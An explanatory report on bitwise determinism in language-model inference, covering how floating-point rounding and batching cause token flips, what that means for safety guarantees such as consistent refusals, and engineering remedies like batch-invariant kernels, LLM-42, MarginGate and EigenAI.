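# Bitwise determinism and safety guarantees for AI models

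## What bitwise determinism is and what a safety guarantee claims

Bitwise determinism is the property that the same input always gives output identical in every bit. A pocket calculator has this property, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, mostly lack it in everyday service. The same model can answer the same prompt in different words, even after the user has turned off all deliberate randomness. This happens because computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the order in which they add and round depends on how the operator serves the request.

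The variation matters for AI safety because developers, customers and regulators want assurance about what a model will do. Suppose a chat model must refuse every request for instructions on making a nerve agent, and it refused all such requests in testing. If rounding differences can change its answers, the tests do not strictly establish how it will answer once deployed. Some researchers hold that nobody can certify such a rule unless outputs are reproducible to the last bit. Others reply that these changes rarely affect behaviour anyone cares about, and that safety claims should be made at a coarser level than exact bits.

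### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania describe the next steps as a loop of adjusting the logits if desired, choosing a token, and appending it to the text, which repeats until a stop condition is met. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and each chosen token becomes part of the input to all later rounds.

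To choose at random, the program first turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-logit tokens. Suppose the only two likely first tokens of the reply to the nerve-agent request are "I", which begins "I can't help with that", with a logit of 8, and "Sure", with a logit of 6. Their probabilities are about 88% and 12% at temperature 1, and about 98% and 2% at temperature 0.5. The logit gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, which is 2 here.

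Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, here "I". *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the simplest decoding strategy. Engineers also call it temperature zero, because the formula gives all the probability to the top token as T approaches zero.

Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. In seeded sampling, the operator fixes the seed so that each run uses the same random numbers. *Trust in AI* (2022) makes the general point that a random model becomes deterministic if the seed is counted as part of the input.

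In theory, greedy decoding and seeded sampling should each return the same text every time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that people very often ask why a fixed seed does not achieve this in practice. The seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities, which can vary between runs. For example, a program might pick "I" whenever the draw is below the probability of "I". If a slight difference in rounding makes that probability 0.88080 in one run and 0.88079 in the next, a draw of 0.880795 produces "I" the first time and "Sure" the second. Greedy decoding involves no draw, but rounding can still change which of two almost equal logits is larger.

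### Rounding, and randomness nobody asked for

Models compute with floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation. Each has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets its scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the format using three significant digits. The number 3450 fits exactly, as 3.45 × 10³, and so does 0.486. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer keeps only 1250.

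Each addition can lose digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. Adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real processors work in binary and usually keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. In this report, numerical drift means the resulting small differences in computed values when neither the model nor the input has changed.

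*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this drift from the randomness that designers want. Sampling at a moderate temperature gives more varied text. Nucleus or top-p sampling keeps that variety while excluding the least likely tokens, by drawing only from the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. Some methods sample several solutions to a mathematics problem and take a vote on the answer. A user can turn off this randomness by choosing greedy decoding, but the drift, which neither user nor developer chose, remains. The refusing model's 12% chance of "Sure" at temperature 1 comes from the model and its settings, so perfect arithmetic would not change it.

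### Identical across what?

Engineers use the word determinism for at least three properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

Determinism across repeated runs means that the same program, running exactly the same workload on the same machine, gives the same bits each time. Language models generally have this property already. Thinking Machines point out that a graphics processor (GPU) multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times returns bitwise equal results every time. The computation of a model's logits typically contains no step whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

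Servers process many users' requests together in batches to make better use of the hardware. A system is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests, or how many, the server processes with it. *Batch Invariance*, the manual page for vLLM-Ascend, a version of the serving software vLLM, includes the order of the requests in its definition. A system can give identical results across repeated runs without being batch-invariant, as an experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) shows. The experimenters ran text sequences through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, one at a time, repeated the run exactly, and then ran the sequences in batches of 32. Over 32,640 token choices, the exact repeat changed none, while batching changed 62, or 0.19%. A change in the chosen token caused by drift alone is called a token flip. Because the exact repeat produced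 no flips, the experiment shows that batching caused them, rather than general instability in the machine. The 0.19% rate comes from one small model in one 16-bit number format and may not carry over to others.

Much confusion about whether a server "is deterministic" comes from not specifying what counts as its input. A server that always gives the same output for the same batch can still give different outputs for the same prompt, because the other requests in the batch can change, and the user can neither see nor control them. Joshi and colleagues take the user's view, in which each user expects identical outputs for identical prompts, whatever else the system is doing.

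An operator can meet that expectation without making the whole system batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) reports deterministic tokens from a server that controls the shapes of the inputs to its kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the processor. *BlockLock* (2026) formally defines this kind of requirement. Under one fixed deployment, a request's logits must be bitwise identical at every step, regardless of which compatible schedule of other requests runs alongside it.

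The words "one fixed deployment" exclude determinism across hardware, which is the hardest of the three to get. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the manual for PyTorch, a software library on which many models run, does not guarantee completely reproducible results across versions of the library or across platforms. It also warns that results may differ between a CPU and a GPU even with identical seeds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs significantly altered a model's responses.

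Different chips can still produce identical bits. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in whole numbers on an Apple chip and on an AMD server chip of a different design, and got byte-identical logits. The result is self-reported in a preprint, and Karim promises to release the code and commands for checking it. Karim cautions that avoiding floating point is neither necessary nor sufficient for a match, which depends on completely specifying number widths, rounding, overflow and the order of operations.

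### What counts as the same output

Two answers can agree at several levels. The table applies them to the model that must refuse nerve-agent requests.

| Level | What has to match | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | Every logit, to the last bit | "I" and "Sure" get exactly the same scores in both runs, and so does every other token at every step |
| Tokens | The text | Both runs return the same refusal, word for word |
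| Meaning or label | The judged outcome | One run returns "I can't help with that", the other "I won't explain this"; both count as refusals |
| Distribution | The frequencies of outcomes over many runs | One answer in a thousand complies this month, and about one in a thousand next month |

Identical logits give identical tokens if the decoding rule and the seed are the same, and identical tokens give the same label if the person or program judging the answers is consistent. Different logits can also give the same tokens. Karim compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a floating-point version and found logits that differed by as much as 0.21, but the top token was the same at 509 of 512 positions. A model can also phrase a refusal in many ways, so the tokens can vary a good deal without a label flip, which is a change in the judged behaviour, such as from refusal to compliance.

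Joshi and colleagues sort these levels into three notions of stability. Their bitwise determinism requires repeated runs to produce the same output sequence in every bit and, implicitly, the same intermediate values. Distributional reproducibility requires only the same frequencies of outcomes across repeated runs, though single outputs differ. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the task outcome stays the same, though the wording may change. They list deterministic decoding, with no sampling, among the conditions for bitwise determinism, which is narrower than necessary. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for letting outsiders check a model's outputs, treats the output as a function of the model, the hardware architecture, the prompt, the seed and the decoding rule. Under that definition, sampled text can also be bitwise reproducible.

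Joshi and colleagues rank the three from strictest to weakest, with semantic stability last, but this ranking is misleading for safety. A model that complies with a tenth of nerve-agent requests, month after month, has distributional reproducibility but no semantic stability in whether it refuses. None of the three is a form of safety, since a model that answers every such request with the same correct recipe is bitwise deterministic.

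### What a guarantee claims

Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) largely agreed that a system they can trust does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and does nothing else. One, in telecommunications, wanted what they expected and "nothing more, nothing less"; another, in educational technology, named repeatability. For a model that refuses a request, "consistently" could mean that it gives the same answer every time or that it refuses every time.

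A safety guarantee has to resolve that ambiguity and specify which prompts and which deployment environment it covers. The deployment environment is the hardware, software, number format and order of operations under which the model runs. The guarantee also has to include the grounds for believing it. Four kinds of grounds recur in the debate.

A replayable record concerns a past event. The operator stores the prompt, model version, seed and settings so that an investigator can later rerun the request and check whether the model produces the logged answer. If someone alleges that the model gave out a nerve-agent recipe in March, a replay could support or undermine the allegation.

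A mathematical proof covers every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. For the refusing model, it might show that a refusing token has the highest logit for every prompt in the set. Such proofs often reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones.

A test result shows only what a model did with the prompts tested. If the model refused all 5,000 prompts on a list, that doesn't establish that it would refuse another. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out the established principles for assuring computer systems that pose significant risks. They regard testing alone as insufficient.

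A statistical bound is an upper limit on a model's failure rate, estimated from tests. If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a defined population and the model complies with none, the tester can state with 95% confidence that it complies with fewer than about one in a thousand prompts from that population. The bound is meant to allow for occasional failures, and it no longer holds if attackers send other kinds of prompts.

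### The two positions

On one view, a guarantee about a model must refer to a fixed computation. If the refusing model computes something slightly different in a busy data centre than it did in the test laboratory, the evidence is about a different computation from the one the public uses. Thinking Machines calls it "defeatism" to accept a little more nondeterminism because systems are already probabilistic, and wants engineers to find and remove the causes. *EigenAI* gives a practical reason for bitwise determinism, which lets two parties settle a dispute over an output by checking whether two files are equal, instead of relying on agreement that is only probable. *LLM-42* (2026) takes a more moderate position, arguing that many uses of language models neither require bitwise reproducibility nor benefit from it, but that evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests (checks that an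 update has broken nothing) do require it.

On the opposing view, a guarantee is about the model's behaviour, and bits are the wrong unit for that. Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model represents a distribution over possible answers, so one reproducible answer per prompt can hide a dangerous answer that sampling would sometimes produce. They would keep bitwise determinism for debugging and regression testing and make distributional reproducibility and semantic stability the normal aims. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reaches a similar conclusion by experiment. Batching flipped some refusals, but rarely, and far more in some models than in others. Kadadekar therefore advises operators to test refusals on the exact model, batch setting and kernels they will use in service, and sees no case for prohibiting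 batching.

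## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

When a server adds the same numbers in a different order, rounding can make some logits slightly higher or lower. If that swaps the top two tokens in the ranking, the model outputs a different token and generates the rest of the answer from it. Most rounding differences don't cause a swap.

### The order of addition

Most programming languages store decimal numbers in a 64-bit format with 53 significant binary digits. This format can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, but just above that point it can hold only the even ones. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 therefore rounds back to 2⁵³, and the order of the operations decides the result:

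(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers makes no difference to the total. Floating-point addition is not.

Language models usually run in much coarser formats. A common one is bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If the two small numbers come first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1 comes first, each small number is too small to change the total on its own, so the total stays at 1. In a 32-bit format both orders give the same bits, but another of the paper's examples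 (0.1, −0.1 and 0.2) gives two different totals even in 32 bits.

### Why other users' requests change the order

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a sum of many products. Thinking Machines explains how kernels divide these sums among a GPU's many cores, which work at the same time. With a large batch, there are enough sums for each core to work through whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add their partial totals at the end. Splitting a sum this way can change the result. If a single core adds the three numbers above in the order 1, 0.0016, 0.0027, it gets 1. If one core holds the 1 while another adds the two small numbers, the combined total is 1.0078125. Real kernels usually keep their running totals in a wider format, which makes such differences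 smaller and rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

Small batches can also require different chip instructions, which add numbers in their own internal order. The order can change again in attention, the part of the model that weighs all the earlier tokens, because its sums run over those tokens and the server may not process them all at once. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, a text of 128 tokens processed all at once takes four blocks. But if the server already holds results for the first 80 tokens and the kernel handles old and new tokens separately, as some do, the text takes three blocks for the first 80 and two for the other 48, which changes the order of addition.

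Thinking Machines traces varying answers to the load on the server, which changes from moment to moment. The load sets the batch size, which sets the order in which numbers are added. A popular alternative explanation is that the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues give a version of it, in which thread scheduling determines the order. Thinking Machines quotes their passage and disagrees. Some kernels do behave this way, but those that compute a model's logits typically do not. The exact repeat in the previous section flipped no tokens, which is consistent with Thinking Machines' view.

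Thinking Machines tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It requested 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Because only the kernels had changed, this is strong evidence that batching caused the differences on that server. A provider that spreads its traffic over several types of chip would have another source of variation.

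The effect of batch size is irregular. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B, running it alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and in a mixed batch of 128. Only the answer from the batch of 8 differed from the answer the prompt got alone, starting at token 58. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that text length matters too. With texts of 256 tokens, batching changed the logit gap at more than half of all steps. At 512 tokens, it changed the gap at no steps, whatever the batch size. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed the gap at no steps, while batches of 8 and 16 changed it at more than half.

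A tester who happened to use 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the system was batch-invariant. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty present this as a warning about measurement and advise against relying on the safe lengths, which are specific to one kernel library, one chip and one model. They also ran the same kind of operation on an Apple computer and got bit-identical results at every size they tried. They infer that sensitivity to batching comes from how engineers write kernels and is not an unavoidable result of floating-point arithmetic.

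### When a token flips

Under greedy decoding, a change in the logits matters only if it changes which one is highest. Let g₁ be the logit gap when a request runs alone, and let g_N be the gap between the same two tokens when it runs in a batch of N. The drift in the gap is

δ = g_N − g₁

The token flips when g_N falls below zero, which happens when δ is negative and larger in size than g₁. If "I" leads "Sure" by 0.03, a drift of −0.05 puts "Sure" ahead, but a drift of −0.02 or +0.05 leaves "I" ahead. In the previous section's example, "I" led by 2, so only a drift below −2 could flip the token. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that a flip occurs when drift lifts any competitor, not just the runner-up, past the leading token.

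The 62 flips that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded fit this condition. All of them were among the 1,405 steps with a gap below 0.05, about 4.4% of which flipped. None of the other 31,235 steps flipped. The largest drift in that run was 0.086, so no step with a wider gap could have flipped. On a GPU of a different generation, the typical drift was almost the same, but the largest was 0.133. A margin that covers the worst case on one chip may therefore be too small for another.

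They then derive a safe margin from Q, the size that 99.9% of their measured drifts do not exceed. They require a gap of more than 2Q, reasoning that the leading logit could fall by Q while the runner-up rises by Q. This counts the same movement twice, because Q already describes drift in the gap, which combines the movements of both logits. If "I" falls by 0.02 and "Sure" rises by 0.03, the gap shrinks by 0.05, and they record a drift of 0.05. A gap larger than Q is enough for at least 99.9% of steps.

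The paper's results are consistent with the smaller margin. In a test on school mathematics problems, Q was 0.75, and the ordinary fine-tuned model flipped only at gaps of 0.5 or less. One version trained to have wider gaps flipped once at 0.875, which is above Q, as a 99.9% figure allows, but far below 2Q. Doubling the margin does give some protection against rare large drifts, although the paper's derivation does not justify it.

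The factor of two is correct when the drift figure applies to each logit separately, because then both logits really can move against each other by the full amount. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measure it that way. Their system recomputes a step in a fixed order whenever the logit gap is below a threshold. They raised the threshold until every test answer matched a reference answer computed in the same fixed order. A threshold of 1 was enough for Llama-3.2-1B, but Llama-3.1-8B needed 4, Qwen2.5-7B needed 8, and a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 needed 16. (A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers.)

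These thresholds are far above 0.05, so the narrow danger zone found with Qwen2.5-0.5B does not apply to all models. With the threshold at 2, about 1.7% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B still differed from the reference, so some flips occurred at gaps of 2 or more. On that model, a rounding difference could reverse even the lead of "I" over "Sure" in the nerve-agent example.

Measuring drift in advance also did not always reveal how large it could get. For the DeepSeek model, the largest drift that Chu and colleagues measured on any single logit was 3.88, which suggests that a threshold of 7.75 should be enough. But even at a threshold of 8, 2.5% of the answers still differed. The largest drift in a sample is only a lower limit on the largest possible drift, and a guarantee based on the flip condition requires an upper limit.

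### How the number format sets the size of the drift

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their measurement in three number formats, using the same small model on an Nvidia L4 GPU. The stored fraction bits in the table are the binary digits a format keeps after the leading 1.

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Smallest non-zero drift | Standard deviation of drift | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
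| 32-bit (float32) | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.0837 | 320 |

Each extra bit of precision halves the gap between neighbouring numbers. Float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, so its gaps are 2³ = 8 times smaller, and float32 has 13 more than float16, so its gaps are 2¹³ = 8,192 times smaller. The smallest non-zero drifts differed by exactly these factors. For logits between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so any non-zero drift is at least that large.

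Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty conclude that engineers can convert a safety margin from one format to another by counting bits, but their table supports this only for the two 16-bit formats, where the standard deviation changed by about the predicted factor of 8. Between float16 and float32 it fell by a factor of about 870 rather than the predicted 8,192, because float32 also records small errors that float16 rounds away. A float16 margin converted to float32 by counting bits would therefore be roughly ten times too narrow. The absence of flips in float32 is good evidence that they are rare in that format, but a test of 32,640 steps on one small model can't rule them out.

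Coarse steps also produce exact ties. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities of two competing tokens at a point where two bfloat16 runs of the same prompt diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, a single bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32. The second pair is practically a tie, so one step of rounding was enough to change the word.

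Du and colleagues found many such ties when they ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 mathematics problems in both bfloat16 and float16. The outputs diverged on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly equal in bfloat16 at the point they measured. The median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 in the problems that diverged, compared with 5.9 at comparable points in problems where the outputs agreed. The amount of error built up across the model's 22 layers did not distinguish steps where the top token changed from steps where it stayed the same.

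### From one token to the rest of the answer

After a flip, the changed token becomes part of the input, so later differences between the two runs are mostly due to their different inputs. Chu and colleagues therefore count flips only up to the point where two runs first diverge. Across five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, running in bfloat16, they found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps.

A long answer is more likely to diverge because it contains more steps at which two tokens are nearly tied, rather than because the error at each step keeps growing. Yuan and colleagues describe rounding errors as accumulating while the model writes. Chu and colleagues tested this by tracking the intermediate values that the server stores for each token. The difference between the batched run and the reference stayed level until the first token flipped, then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82, depending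 on the model.

If each step had the same probability p of flipping, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in an answer of n tokens would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.19%, the rate in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's first experiment, a 256-token answer would have about a 38% chance of diverging. With p = 0.48%, the rate Chu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, a 1,000-token answer would diverge about 99% of the time.

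Steps are not independent. The arithmetic for a fixed batch is the same every time, so rerunning that batch cannot flip a stable token. Near-ties also tend to cluster, because a passage that could be worded in many ways has more of them than one with standard wording. For a given average rate, clustering concentrates the flips in fewer answers, so fewer answers diverge than the formula predicts. The 0.19% rate comes from running the model over existing text, and near-ties may be more or less common when the model writes its own answers.

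The formula can still work well. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a fine-tuned model answer 256 school mathematics questions in bfloat16, 197 of about 30,000 steps mismatched. The answers averaged 119 tokens, so the formula predicts that 54% would diverge, and 53.8% did. For the version trained to have wider gaps, it predicts 39%, and 38.1% diverged. Dependence between steps made little difference here, but the test covered only one small model and one kind of question.

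Other comparisons also show differences building up as the answer gets longer. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compares float32 with bfloat16 on three models. The two formats gave different first tokens for 2% to 3.4% of prompts, but by the 20th token they disagreed for 29% to 34%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) covers reasoning models running in bfloat16 on different types of GPU. When two answers diverged, they did so after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and test. The answers ran to thousands of tokens.

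### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues measured how this divergence affects test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its standard deviation across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

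The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's summary is a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst scores. With 12 configurations, a standard deviation that large means the best and worst must have differed by at least six problems out of 30. The "9,000 tokens difference" in answer length is also a standard deviation, calculated for each problem and then averaged. This is a large variation, since the model could write at most 32,768 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, the corresponding figure was 211 tokens.

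A 30-problem test exaggerates the effect on accuracy, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. Gains on some problems largely cancelled losses on others. In float32, only 2.2% of the answers diverged.

### Drift when tokens are sampled

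Drift also affects sampled text, where steps without near-ties are at risk too. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Reproducibility* by recording token probabilities instead of finished text. They ran ten questions 50 times each, in batches with other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four types of chip. For about 90% of the probabilities, the lowest and highest values over the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart, while for roughly 1% the difference reached 5%. The larger differences occurred where a token's probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9, although the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities.

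The formula that turns logits into probabilities explains why the same drift changes some probabilities more than others. With only two possible tokens and a temperature of 1, a small drift δ in the gap between their logits changes the leading token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A drift of 0.1 changes a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, one of 88% by about 1 point, and one of 99% by 0.1 points.

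In the nerve-agent example, where "I" leads by 2, a drift of 0.1 cannot change the token under greedy decoding, but under seeded sampling it changes the token for about one random draw in a hundred. When one token is clearly ahead, a fixed seed therefore protects against drift less well than greedy decoding does.

Whether larger batches make drift worse is unsettled. Fu and colleagues found that the variation in probabilities increased with batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no change between batches of 2 and 64. The three studies measured different things, so their results may not conflict, but an operator cannot assume that small batches are safer.

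Yuan and colleagues also argue that drift makes the average scores of sampled answers less reliable. On AIME'24, with 16 samples per problem, average accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points across configurations. Chance alone could account for this, since sampling 16 answers to each of 30 problems can produce a standard deviation of up to about 2.3 points. Drift may have only cancelled the effect of the fixed seed, so that each configuration drew a fresh set of answers from much the same distribution. With 64 samples per problem, one model's scores varied less in bfloat16 than in float32, which is hard to explain if drift was the main cause of the variation.

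### Different text and different behaviour

Token flips are common in long answers, but many of them don't change anything a user would care about. For example, if one answer gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens and another gives it as New York City, both are correct because Queens is part of New York City.

Du and colleagues measured how often a change in the text of an answer also changes whether the answer is correct. Across six models, 49% to 100% of answers differed between bfloat16 and float16. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical tokens in both formats for only 26.2% of the problems, but the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed for 97.6% of the full set. The model solves about half of these problems, so the agreement does not come only from failing in both formats. On school mathematics problems, switching the format changed whether the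 same model's final answer was correct for 19% of the questions. How often the outcome changes therefore depends on the task as well, and an operator cannot infer it from the rate of token flips alone.

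## Ways to make outputs bit-identical and what they cost

Rounding makes results differ between runs only when the order of operations changes, so the most direct remedy is to fix that order. Engineers can also compute in whole numbers, where order doesn't matter, or allow rounding differences and then replace any tokens they changed. Each method keeps some part of the system constant, and changing that part can bring the differences back.

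### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each token in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines published a set of such kernels in 2025, and the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes based on the same idea. The server can still batch requests freely, but its kernels can no longer divide a sum among idle cores when the batch is small.

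Batch-invariant kernels can be much slower than standard ones. According to *LLM-42*, Nvidia's standard matrix multiplication reached 527 trillion operations per second in a test where Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194. In another test, a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, throughput fell to 415 tokens per second because the server had to run the whole batch through batch-invariant kernels. Over a range of workloads, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%.

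Those figures come from an early version of SGLang, and immature kernels may account for much of the loss. The slow multiplication kernel also lacked optimisations, unrelated to the order of addition, for recent chips. *EigenAI* reports that its own fixed-order kernels reach 95% to 98% of the standard speed on the same generation of GPU, though the company was measuring its own product.

A server can also use more than one kernel. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses two attention kernels when it generates text. One gives each text to a single GPU core when there is enough work for the whole chip, and the other spreads a text over several cores when there isn't. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any bits of the output.

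### 32-bit computation and LayerCast

Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic to anyone who reports results from a single greedy run. It makes the drift so small that few near-ties flip, but it doesn't fix the order of operations, so some still do, as in the 2.2% of answers that diverged in the previous section. They report that it takes about twice the memory and twice the running time of bfloat16.

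Their lower-memory version, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to 32 bits just before multiplying. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit computation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. It does not save time. When Chu and colleagues timed five models on an Nvidia A6000, LayerCast took 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as ordinary bfloat16.

The advantage of 32-bit computation is that it helps across different hardware. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 configurations, which included two types of GPU, and the answers mostly agreed across both. That is enough to stabilise a test score but not to guarantee a particular answer, because some near-ties may be so close that even 32-bit drift can flip them.

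### LLM-42: decode, verify, roll back

Most GPU kernels add numbers in the same order for all inputs of the same size, regardless of a token's position in the batch. *LLM-42* uses this property. Its server generates text at full speed in batches of varying size, then checks the tokens in batches of fixed size.

Suppose the server checks four tokens at a time. It has one confirmed token and drafts three more with its ordinary kernels. The verifier, which is the same model, processes all four in one pass and computes which token should follow each. If all three drafts match the verifier's tokens, the server releases them along with the token the verifier computed to follow the third draft. If only the first draft matches, the server keeps it, replaces the second with the verifier's token and discards the third. Every pass therefore confirms at least one new token.

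The server also overwrites the values it stored during drafting with the verifier's, because the two may differ in their last bits even where the tokens agree, and that difference could change a later token.

The extra computing time depends on how many tokens the server checks at once, called the window. Checking takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with small windows, because a GPU works inefficiently on so little data, but only 0.05 milliseconds with a window of 512. But the server has to redo more work after a mismatch when the window is long. It regenerated about 7% of tokens with a window of 32, and 46% with a window of 256. To address both problems, the developers check short windows from several requests together, for example eight windows of 32 tokens.

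LLM-42 needs to check only the requests that require deterministic output. In the test with 11 requests, one of which required it, the server produced 911 tokens per second instead of 415. When every request required it, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads where all the requests were available at the start. It was slower with light live traffic, partly because the prototype pauses every request during a check.

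The guarantee fails if any kernel in the verifier gives results that depend on a token's place in the batch. One common method of summing partial results from several GPUs does, so the operator must choose another. Many servers save time by reusing stored values when two requests begin with the same text, but the prototype can't do this.

### MarginGate: check only the close calls

Chu and colleagues reduce the checking further with MarginGate, which checks only steps with a small logit gap. The table shows its overhead in batches of eight, at the lowest gap threshold that made every test answer match. "Added time" is relative to ordinary bfloat16.

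| Model | Threshold | Steps checked | Added time, MarginGate | Added time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model (7B) | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

MarginGate saves a good deal of time on three of the models and almost none on Qwen2.5-7B. On the reasoning model, it takes longer than checking every token. This may be partly because the prototype has to go back and restart generation after each correction. Most checks also find nothing wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, MarginGate checks 18.6% of steps to catch flips at 0.48% of them, or about 39 checks per flip.

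MarginGate's guarantee is weaker than LLM-42's because it assumes that no step above the threshold will flip. Chu and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of mathematics problems, using batches that each repeated a single prompt. They applied the same thresholds to three other datasets but report only the running time for these, so it is unclear whether the answers still matched. The method covers only greedy decoding, and it fixes the tokens but not the logits, which still drift at the steps it skips.

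### EigenAI: fix the whole environment

In *EigenAI*, each request specifies the GPU model, the driver version, the exact software package, the decoding rule and the seed, and the operator must run it in that environment. EigenAI's kernels add numbers in a fixed tree, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs. Cores never add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

The developers ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs and computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, from each prompt, its logits and its tokens. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. None matched between an H100 and an older A100, although the logits differed by only about 0.0000001. A difference that small would rarely change a token, but comparing hashes doesn't show whether two outputs differ slightly or completely.

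Bit-identical outputs on one type of GPU also depend on the hardware working properly. During testing, faulty memory made outputs vary until the developers turned on error correction. A driver update can change the bits too, so an operator who wants to reproduce last year's answers has to keep last year's software and the GPUs it ran on.

### Whole-number arithmetic

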